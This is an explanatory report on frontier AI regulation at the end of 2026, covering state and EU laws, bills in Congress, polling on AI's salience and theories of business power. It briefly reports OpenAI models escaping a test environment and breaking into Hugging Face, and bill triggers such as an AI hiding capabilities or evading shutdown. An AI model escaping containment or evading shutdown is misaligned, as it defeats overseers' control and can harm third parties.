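# When public opinion could force binding rules on frontier AI

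## What binding rules on frontier AI are, and where they stand at the end of 2026

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law that governs how companies develop and release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. At the end of 2026 this body of law is small. Three American states have passed statutes, and the European Union has one. The United States Congress, which has authority over most of the companies concerned, has several bills before it but has passed no comprehensive law. Yet polls in many countries find that large majorities favour regulating AI. What it would take for voters to get binding rules passed depends at least as much on how legislatures work as on what AI does.

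A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. That definition is hard for a court to apply, so legislators use measurable proxies. The usual one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. California's statute and the most detailed bill in the House of Representatives set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union sets it at 10²⁵. Legislators then add a test of the developer's size, measured by revenue or spending, so that the heavier duties fall on a handful of firms. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given ability, so a dangerous model can fall below a fixed threshold. The House bill would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. Governments also disagree about where to set thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state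 bills with foreign rules, notes that small differences in definition and scope have often delayed legislation.

Binding regulation means legal duties on developers that a public authority or a court can enforce with penalties or orders. Voluntary commitments are not binding, even when a government has brokered them. The safety policies that large AI companies write for themselves are also voluntary, but they become binding once a law makes the company liable for breaking them.

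### A ladder of strictness

Rules on developers differ in how much they take out of the developer's hands. From mild to severe:

1. Disclosure: the developer must publish its safety policy and the main facts about each new model.
2. Incident reporting: the developer must tell an authority when something has gone wrong, such as a theft of the model or a loss of control over it.
3. Independent audit: an outsider checks whether the developer does what its policy promises, or whether the policy is good enough.
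4. Power to order corrections: an authority can make the developer change its safeguards.
5. Power to block a release: an authority can keep a model off the market, or suspend one already in use.
6. Moratorium: nobody may build or release systems of a certain kind, for a period or until some condition holds.

Disclosure, reporting and audit requirements give outsiders more information, but the company still decides what to release. Once an authority can order corrections, an official can overrule the company, so the industry will probably resist that power more strongly. A law can include stronger powers without all the weaker ones. For example, one bill now in Congress combines incident reports with a shutdown power but doesn't require audits.

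### When opinion forces a law

Public opinion forces a law when legislators would not have passed it without fear of the voters. This is a demanding test, because many laws match public opinion without being caused by it.

Companies sometimes want regulation, usually because they prefer one rule to many. Many in the AI industry have favoured a federal law that overrides state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Officials can also act on their own alarm. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how senior figures in the Trump administration dismissed for months the idea that AI endangered national security. They changed their tone without an intervening election, in response to Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyber operations that the developer Anthropic announced in April 2026.

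Legislators can have mixed motives, and the text of a statute seldom reveals them. Their conduct is better evidence of public pressure, such as when one reverses a position after a colleague loses a seat over it, or when they keep a clause that the industry fought to the end. By that standard, a federal law that freed companies from state rules in return for duties they already perform would be weak evidence of public pressure, however well it polled.

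### The laws already passed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is on the two lowest rungs. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and are legally bound to follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The statute also protects employee whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

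New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's first version would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In negotiations, Governor Kathy Hochul made removing that ban a condition of signing the bill. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, identifies the Illinois requirement for independent third-party audits as the main difference.

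The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of models above the Act's compute threshold must test them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's powers to enforce these duties began in August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Union has delayed other parts of the Act.

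### The bills before Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In June they had circulated a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws.

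The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish a risk framework, comply with it and pay for a yearly outside audit. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also open their records to an "independent verification organisation", a private assessor that the department licenses. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation per day.

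The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or escape from control. The bill gives assessors a loose standard, because it treats such risks as acceptably mitigated when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh them. A company that makes a plausible case for very large benefits could therefore pass even if its model is quite dangerous.

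An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend the model's development, release or internal use by the company. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary bears the burden of proof, and can then go to court. Defying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime. The bill therefore reaches the blocking rung, but only for emergencies, and nobody would need permission to release a model. Because each order must state the conditions for lifting it, the Secretary could in practice order corrections too.

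On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to her statement carried by Targeted News Service. The terms above are from the July version.

Three other House members, two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks on the developers' work, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. These provisions put it roughly level with the FRONTIER Act on the ladder. The main difference is that it would let states pass stronger laws. The sponsors had not yet introduced a bill and were still asking for comments on the text.

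The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model. Companies would have to build the technical means to comply. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill covers firms with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and, generally, models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Possible triggers include an AI's attempts to hide its capabilities or evade a shutdown, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. Companies would also have to report incidents. Fines run up to $20 million a day.

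Both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act came out two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) covered the two bills together for that reason. The incident can explain the bills' timing and some of their urgency, but it could not have prompted the FRONTIER Act, because work on that bill had begun by June.

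The serious effort in the Senate is a draft bill that the majority leader, John Thune, and the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The senators had published no text by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described what was known. Developers would owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. A later Reuters story, republished by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), added that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, though it was unclear what would count as reasonable.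 If the blocking power survived in roughly this form, the draft would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act, because an official could act before a model's release without waiting for an emergency.

It may not survive. At the end of September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to come in the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other senators' proposals, including a Senate kill switch bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley and a call from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Only Sanders's ban is on the moratorium rung. Senators expected none of these proposals to advance.

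### Preemption and veto points

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can write a federal rule as a floor, which lets states add duties, or as a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise a floor. The FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling for state rules on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. According to its summary, it targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI and their protections for children, and their attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal duties. The Senate draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks.

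Companies want a federal law mainly because it would preempt state laws, which is also the main reason many supporters of regulation object to one. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it displaced so much state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have suspended for three years all state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Some conservatives also object to preemption. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, told reporters it was a "non-starter". A federal law can thus leave developers with fewer binding duties than before, so its passage alone would not show that the public had got what it wanted.

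Congress has many veto points, stages at which someone can stop a bill, and AI bills have been stalling at the early ones. Senator Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess. In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but by mid-September the leadership had brought none of them to a vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

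Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard could follow. The new majority will run the committees and decide which bills reach the floor. It can also hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), tells AI companies to prepare for more of both. Passing legislation will be harder. Ending a filibuster, the Senate practice of blocking a bill by refusing to close debate, takes 60 of 100 votes, so Democrats will need Republican support. President Donald Trump said in September that existing powers over technology companies were adequate, which suggests that he would veto new rules. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Sponsors could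 attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence authorisation, but that bill can be filibustered too.

Pressure on Democrats alone can produce hearings and House votes. But for a federal statute to become law before 2029, many Republican legislators would have to fear their own voters on this issue, or the president would have to change his mind. State legislatures face neither the filibuster nor a presidential veto, which helps explain why the only American statutes on frontier safety so far are state laws.

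### The argument in six premises

The case that public opinion could bring binding rules on frontier AI is a chain, and it fails if any link does. The links are not independent, since one large event could strengthen several at once. If all of them hold, legislators pass rules that they would otherwise have left alone:

1. Most people want rules on AI.
2. Enough of them care about it for the issue to affect how they vote.
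3. Something opens a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide.
4. Legislators, including those whose votes a bill needs to get past the filibuster and the veto, fear these voters more than they fear the AI industry.
5. The demand reaches frontier models and does not spend itself on another target, such as data centres or children's chatbots.
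6. Rivalry with China does not turn the demand around, into a case for building faster with fewer rules.

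## Why broad support for AI rules has not made AI a priority for voters

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but hardly any name AI when pollsters ask which issue matters most. Both findings can be true because polls measure four different things. Direction is whether people favor or oppose more rules. Intensity is how strongly they feel. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. Willingness to change a vote is whether a candidate's position on AI would lead them to pick someone else. Legislators worried about losing their seats have the most reason to care about this last measure, but published polls provide the least information about it.

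### Direction and intensity

Pollsters usually measure the direction of opinion with an agree-or-disagree statement or a choice between more rules and fewer. Polls of this kind show a large majority of Americans in favour of more regulation. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in October 2026 that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). More regulation was favoured by 61 per cent of Republicans and even by 57 per cent of people who said they love the technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a different question and got a similar result, with 65 per cent saying the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent saying it had done too much.

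Support extends to particular rules. At the end of September, 86 per cent of Americans backed independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all, a position close to the moratorium rung of the ladder. Support is not limited to the United States. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", as reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Average agreement was well above the midpoint in every country and highest in China, Britain and the United States.

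When asked in May how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, 40 per cent of registered voters said extremely urgent and another 37 per cent said very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Fox News). Many people also see a personal stake. Half of the 4,531 adults Ipsos (2026) interviewed for Reuters on 3–8 June feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. The fear was more common among Democrats, at 61 per cent, than Republicans, at 47 per cent (The Star 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*).

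Respondents can call every issue urgent on these scales, so a survey that measures several worries on the same scale is more informative. The Pew Research Center ran one on 6–12 July with 3,554 adults. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) report in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* that 49 per cent were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. That is a high share, but 54 per cent were very concerned about the price of electricity and 56 per cent about the price of petrol, and the costs of healthcare, food and housing worried large majorities.

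### Salience

The strictest test of salience is an open question, in which people must bring up the issue themselves. For decades, Gallup has asked Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and accepted more than one answer. In Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), based on 1,200 telephone interviews on 1–19 July, fewer than half of 1 per cent of adults gave an answer in the category "Advancement of computers/technology", compared with 28 per cent for poor government leadership and 12 per cent for immigration. By the autumn, the technology category had reached 1 per cent in Gallup's running table, *Most Important Problem*.

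Some worry about AI may be counted in other categories, since a person who expects to lose a job to a chatbot might answer "jobs". But only 1 per cent named unemployment or jobs in July, and 3 per cent in June, so that category can't include much of it. Some answers about the economy in general could also reflect worry about AI.

Answers to Pew's July survey depended heavily on the form of the question. Pew asked 1,793 respondents to write down the one issue they would most like congressional candidates in their district to talk about. Two per cent wrote something about technology or AI, 27 per cent named an economic issue, and another 27 per cent had no answer. A different 1,761 respondents got the same question with a short list that left AI out. Healthcare rose from 4 per cent in the open version to 19 per cent with the list, and the economy rose from 27 to 47 per cent. Much of the apparent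 salience of listed issues therefore comes from people recognising an issue and agreeing that it matters. AI's share would probably have risen too if Pew had put it on the list.

Both the Pew and the July Gallup interviews ended before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so neither could capture any reaction to it.

Polls that have respondents choose from a list of issues give higher figures, and the figures rise with the number of choices allowed. When the political magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and let them pick two top issues, 6 per cent picked AI. In the same poll, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that a quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

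If 27 per cent of voters think AI will probably end humanity, and 25 per cent think so without ranking AI as a top issue, then only about 2 per cent both expect extinction and rank AI as a top issue. So roughly 7 per cent of those who expect extinction rank AI as a top issue, against 6 per cent of voters in general. Rounding makes that 7 per cent very uncertain, but the difference is clearly small. Expecting extinction has almost no effect on voters' priorities, though it ought to outweigh every other political concern. Many of these respondents were probably giving a hunch about a distant possibility when they ticked "likely". Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

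Navigator Research's poll makes it easiest for AI to be chosen, because respondents pick five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. No other issue Navigator tested grew as much over the year. AI is now level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44) and healthcare (41).

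By March, Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, had found the same combination of low rank and fast growth. Its *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides based on several online surveys, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues in importance but shows that it had risen more than any other over the previous year. People who want action on AI tend to quote the rise, while sceptics tend to quote the rank. The two findings are compatible, because an issue that starts near the bottom has the most room to climb. Blue Rose does not make clear which question or sample produced the ranking, and the ranking alone does not show how far apart the issues are. The issue in 29th place might trail the one in 15th by two points or by twenty. Navigator's later figures make the growth more credible, although they also come from the progressive side.

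The campaign did not change the order of voters' top priorities. In late October, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war still led the list, according to Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI, said AI was not most Americans' chief concern and should not be, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese report on an October Reuters/Ipsos poll.

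### Whether question wording inflates support

It is reasonable to suspect that pollsters create the apparent support for AI rules by how they conduct their surveys, in which case there would be no gap between support and voters' priorities to explain. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warned that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Some respondents agree with almost any statement put to them, and many have never thought about AI policy before being asked.

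Polls differ widely on how many people think AI is moving too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters said so. Blue Rose found 57 per cent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a figure of 64 per cent, from a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put it above 70 per cent, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). Real changes in opinion may explain some of this 20-point gap, but quoting any one of these figures to the nearest percentage point is overconfident. Only 8 per cent of AP-NORC's respondents, however, said AI was developing too slowly.

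The harshest criticism of such polling is *Polling as Propaganda*, a reply to Blue Rose from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological growth. ITIF calls the survey a Democratic messaging document. The charge is fair, because the last slide shows how much various videos raise support for Democrats. One script says AI will eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years, and ITIF points out that no mainstream research supports anything close to that number.

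ITIF also objects to poll questions that pose false choices. In a Blue Rose poll of 6,594 people in March, 58 per cent said the government should put help for workers who lose their jobs to AI first, even if it limits what tech companies earn. Another 20 per cent chose incentives for those companies to outcompete the world, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". ITIF is right that this reveals little, because few people will choose an option that explicitly mentions eliminating jobs in their own country. Even with neutral wording, the question would be weak evidence of support for safety rules, because it is about compensation and profits.

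Other parts of ITIF's attack are weaker. ITIF says Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite" before measuring their views. But the "rigged" question ran in December 2025 and the choice between workers and profits in March 2026, in separate surveys, so the order of the slides does not reflect how the questions were asked. ITIF also complains that Blue Rose buried its most balanced result, in which 44 per cent were optimistic about AI's future development and 41 per cent pessimistic. That complaint is itself selective, because Blue Rose also asked about AI's long-term impact on society, and there pessimists outnumbered optimists by 39 per cent to 18.

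The questions about job loss contain a better example of inflation, which ITIF missed. Fifty-six per cent of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52 per cent were concerned about such a loss for any reason. The first number should not exceed the second, because losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. Apparently, mentioning AI adds some worry by itself.

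None of this weakens the finding that AI ranks 29th. A firm looking for a winning message about AI had no motive to understate the issue's importance. ITIF itself acknowledges that the public's anxieties are real.

Poll questions test support for AI rules most fairly when they mention the possible downsides of regulation. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority still wanted AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks when the question mentioned a downside. The plainest question about lost innovation comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September. Asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", 76 per cent chose safety and 12 per cent innovation. Among Republicans, 73 per cent chose safety and 18 per cent innovation.

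Opponents of regulation most often argue that it could make the United States fall behind China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. More Republicans took that position than the opposing one. Most voters in an earlier survey by the same firm also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down, so they care about the race but give stricter rules priority. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report similar results from AP-NORC. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

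Respondents still favor AI rules on balance after hearing each of the obvious counterarguments once, in a single sentence. A year of advertising about Chinese AI would be a stronger test of that support, and voters who give AI low priority are the most likely to change their minds.

### What would change a vote

Polls that ask people whether AI matters to their vote are weak evidence that it is a priority, because respondents can say yes without giving up their preferred party or position on abortion or taxes. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed almost 6,200 people, reports that most Americans support strong AI rules and say they are willing to vote on the matter. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81 per cent of voters call it essential or important for the 2028 presidential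 candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

Conjoint experiments are designed to make people give up one thing they want for another. The researcher shows each respondent two hypothetical candidates side by side and asks which one they would vote for. A computer randomly assigns each candidate's party, age, experience and positions on several issues. Over thousands of choices, candidates who favour AI rules and candidates who oppose them will be alike on average in every other respect, so any difference in how often respondents pick them is the effect of the AI position. The researcher can then compare that effect with the effect of a position on healthcare, or of belonging to the other party. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) explain the method with the example of candidates running against Donald Trump in 2020.

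Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in which respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI, rather than pairs of candidates. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals that put safety first won about 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44. This 12-point gap was roughly four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. These results are better evidence of which way opinion leans than answers to an agree-or-disagree question, because respondents had to choose between two good things. But respondents considered only AI, and the proposals concerned its use in workplaces, policing and war, so the study cannot show whether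 anyone would vote against a candidate they otherwise supported because of frontier models. An experiment with candidates could test this. Nobody in this debate has supplied one, and it would be the most useful addition to the polling.

A hypothetical voter shows how support for AI regulation and concern about AI can have no effect on a vote. She is a Republican nurse in a district her party usually wins. She wants more regulation of AI and is very concerned about it, and when a pollster asks whether it could wipe out humanity, she says that is likely. But she names the price of groceries as the country's most important problem, and her top two issues are the cost of living and healthcare. She does not know how her congressman voted on any AI bill, and in November she votes for him again. Pollsters count her as a supporter of regulation who thinks catastrophe is likely, but her congressman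 did not lose her vote by ignoring those views.

Now suppose the district has 300,000 voters. If 6 per cent of them put AI in their top two issues, as in The Argument's poll, that is 18,000 people. Suppose 80 per cent of those, or 14,400, want stricter rules. In Pew's July survey, 39 per cent of registered voters did not know enough about their representative to say whether they wanted him or her back, so it is generous to assume that 60 per cent of the 14,400 know the congressman's record on AI. If one in ten of these would switch parties over it, he loses about 860 votes and his opponent gains as many, which shrinks his margin by about 0.6 percentage points. That would change the result only in a very close race. If 20 per cent of voters put AI in their top two and the other assumptions stayed the same, his margin would shrink by nearly 2 points, enough to worry anyone in a marginal seat.

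The switching rate matters as much as salience, and it depends on whether voters see a difference between the parties on AI. Those who see none have little reason to switch, even if they care a great deal about the issue. In July most did not see one. Pew found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with 33 per cent on the budget deficit and 25 per cent on crime. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent thought neither could do a good job. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage in September, so voters may be starting to see a difference.

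### What a rise in salience would look like

In Gallup's monthly figures for 2026, two issues rose suddenly and then fell back. The share of respondents naming immigration doubled from 10 per cent in January to 20 per cent in February, then fell to 11 per cent by April. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from almost nothing in February to 8 per cent in April, after the United States had gone to war with Iran, and fell to 3 per cent by July. A real event can raise an issue's share of answers to an open question by ten points within a month, but most of that gain can disappear within three months, which is less time than it takes to pass a bill. For AI, the important figure is therefore its share several months after whatever event raised it.

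AI will probably rise first in polls that ask people to choose from a list of issues, because people recognise an issue before they name it unprompted. The share choosing AI in Navigator's poll rose from 11 to 21 per cent between August and October, in the months after the Hugging Face incident, which looks like this early stage. If AI does not also rise in answers to open-ended questions during 2027, the increase in Navigator's poll mostly reflected recognition.

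None of these pollsters says how many voters must name an issue before Congress legislates on it, and older results suggest that there is no single threshold. When Pew put a similar open question to registered voters in June 2002, 12 per cent named national security, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security that November. In June 2018, 19 per cent named immigration, and the House voted down two immigration bills the same month. Eight per cent named guns, four months after the Parkland school shooting, but Congress passed no major gun law until 2022. Only 3 per cent named drugs, including opioids, and that October Congress passed a large opioid law almost unanimously. Pew conducted those earlier surveys by telephone, so comparisons with its mostly online 2026 survey are rough, but AI's 2 per cent is lower than all of these figures. The opioid law shows that an issue few voters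 name can still produce legislation when it faces little wealthy opposition. Binding rules on frontier AI would have to pass over the objections of some of the richest companies in the world.

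## When mass opinion defeats organised business

Companies can defeat a majority of the public partly because of their money and partly because there are few of them. The economist Mancur Olson explained the advantage of small numbers in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a law benefits everyone in a group, each member gets the benefit whether or not they worked for it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Contributing makes sense only if a member's own share of the gain is worth more than the time and money they put in, and in a large group that share is tiny.

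Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $200 million and would be worth $20 to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $5 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company could sensibly spend tens of millions on lobbyists to stop it. Hardly anyone would give up an afternoon for $20, especially if they would get the same benefit when other people got the rule passed.

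Olson's theory is better at explaining why companies win than why they lose. American car makers were few, rich and well organised, yet Congress imposed safety standards on them in 1966.

### Where frontier AI falls in Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson accounted for such defeats by asking separately who pays for a policy and who gains from it. Costs and benefits can each fall on a few people or on many, which gives four kinds of politics:

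| | Many people gain | A few people gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics, such as state pensions | Client politics, such as farm subsidies |
| **A few people pay** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety standards | Interest-group politics, such as labour law, where employers face unions |

Rules on frontier AI resemble car safety rules in that a handful of companies would pay for them and almost anyone might benefit. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because the many who stand to gain won't organise by themselves. Someone has to act for them, usually a legislator, campaigner or journalist who publicises the problem and makes the opponents look bad. Ralph Nader did this for car safety, and his campaign benefited when it came out in the Senate that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate him. A law on frontier AI would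 probably also need a stubborn entrepreneur, a scandal or both. It would be harder to pass than car safety law because nobody can identify the people it would save from an AI catastrophe, whereas around 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads when Congress acted.

A federal law that only cancelled state AI laws would be client politics, since developers would gain and everybody else would lose a little protection. The same companies can therefore be in a strong position on one bill and a weak one on another. They can also try to change how people see a bill, for example by warning that safety rules will slow the whole economy and so hurt everyone, not just developers.

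### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist now at Oxford, studied who wrote the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. His main finding, stated in the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2010), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". While voters ignore a subject, a politician gains nothing by fighting the managers who care about it. Governments hand such subjects to expert committees, and companies supply many of the experts. Journalists rely on the same experts for explanations and quotations. These advantages weaken once politicians think voters are watching.

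Culpepper (2021) later qualified the theory in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, noting that the public has a limited attention span, so voters can discipline politicians on only a few issues at once. Companies also have structural power, which means that governments give way to them to secure their investment, even if nobody lobbies. But business is often divided, and a government can use the divisions. When British ministers made clear after the financial crisis that they would impose structural reforms on large banks, each bank began fighting for terms that suited its own business.

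AI developers are divided too. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while much of the industry preferred to wait for a federal law. That division makes some law more likely, but not necessarily a strict one. In a June 2026 interview, Culpepper said he thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted regulation on his own terms (*Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, Democracy Paradox).

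If companies' advantage comes from expertise, it should show when agencies ask for advice. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least through public comments. The researchers counted citations but did not trace their effect on policy, so the study offers little evidence about who gets their way. Ordinary people also contribute little in such settings. The researchers excluded 10,452 comments as too short to contain much of substance, and individuals had written about 80 per cent of those.

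Mark Smith studied American lawmaking since the Second World War in *American Business and Political Power* (2000) and concluded that business loses when it is united, unless the public is on its side. The issues that unite companies across the economy, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most media coverage, so voters learn enough to hold their representatives to account. This finding contradicts Olson less than it first seems to, because companies do better on narrow matters that nobody covers. Smith and Culpepper therefore agree that attention hurts business. Smith's argument is discouraging for frontier AI regulation, because strict rules on a few developers would not threaten most companies. On his account, such an issue can stay obscure until something other than a united business lobby draws attention to it.

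### Whether policy follows opinion at all

The best-known statistical study of who influences US policy implies that mass opinion hardly matters. Martin Gilens, a political scientist, collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favoured a particular policy change. He estimated support for each change among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, checked whether the government made the change within four years, and recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page combined these data in one statistical model and concluded that affluent people and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had little or none.

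Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class mostly want the same things. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the same proposals and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53 per cent of the time. "Affluent" is also a misleading word for the 90th percentile. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, points out that it meant a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two schoolteachers earn in Bakersfield, California. The preferences of this group and of the median earner have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. With preferences so similar, it is very hard to tell which group politicians were listening to.

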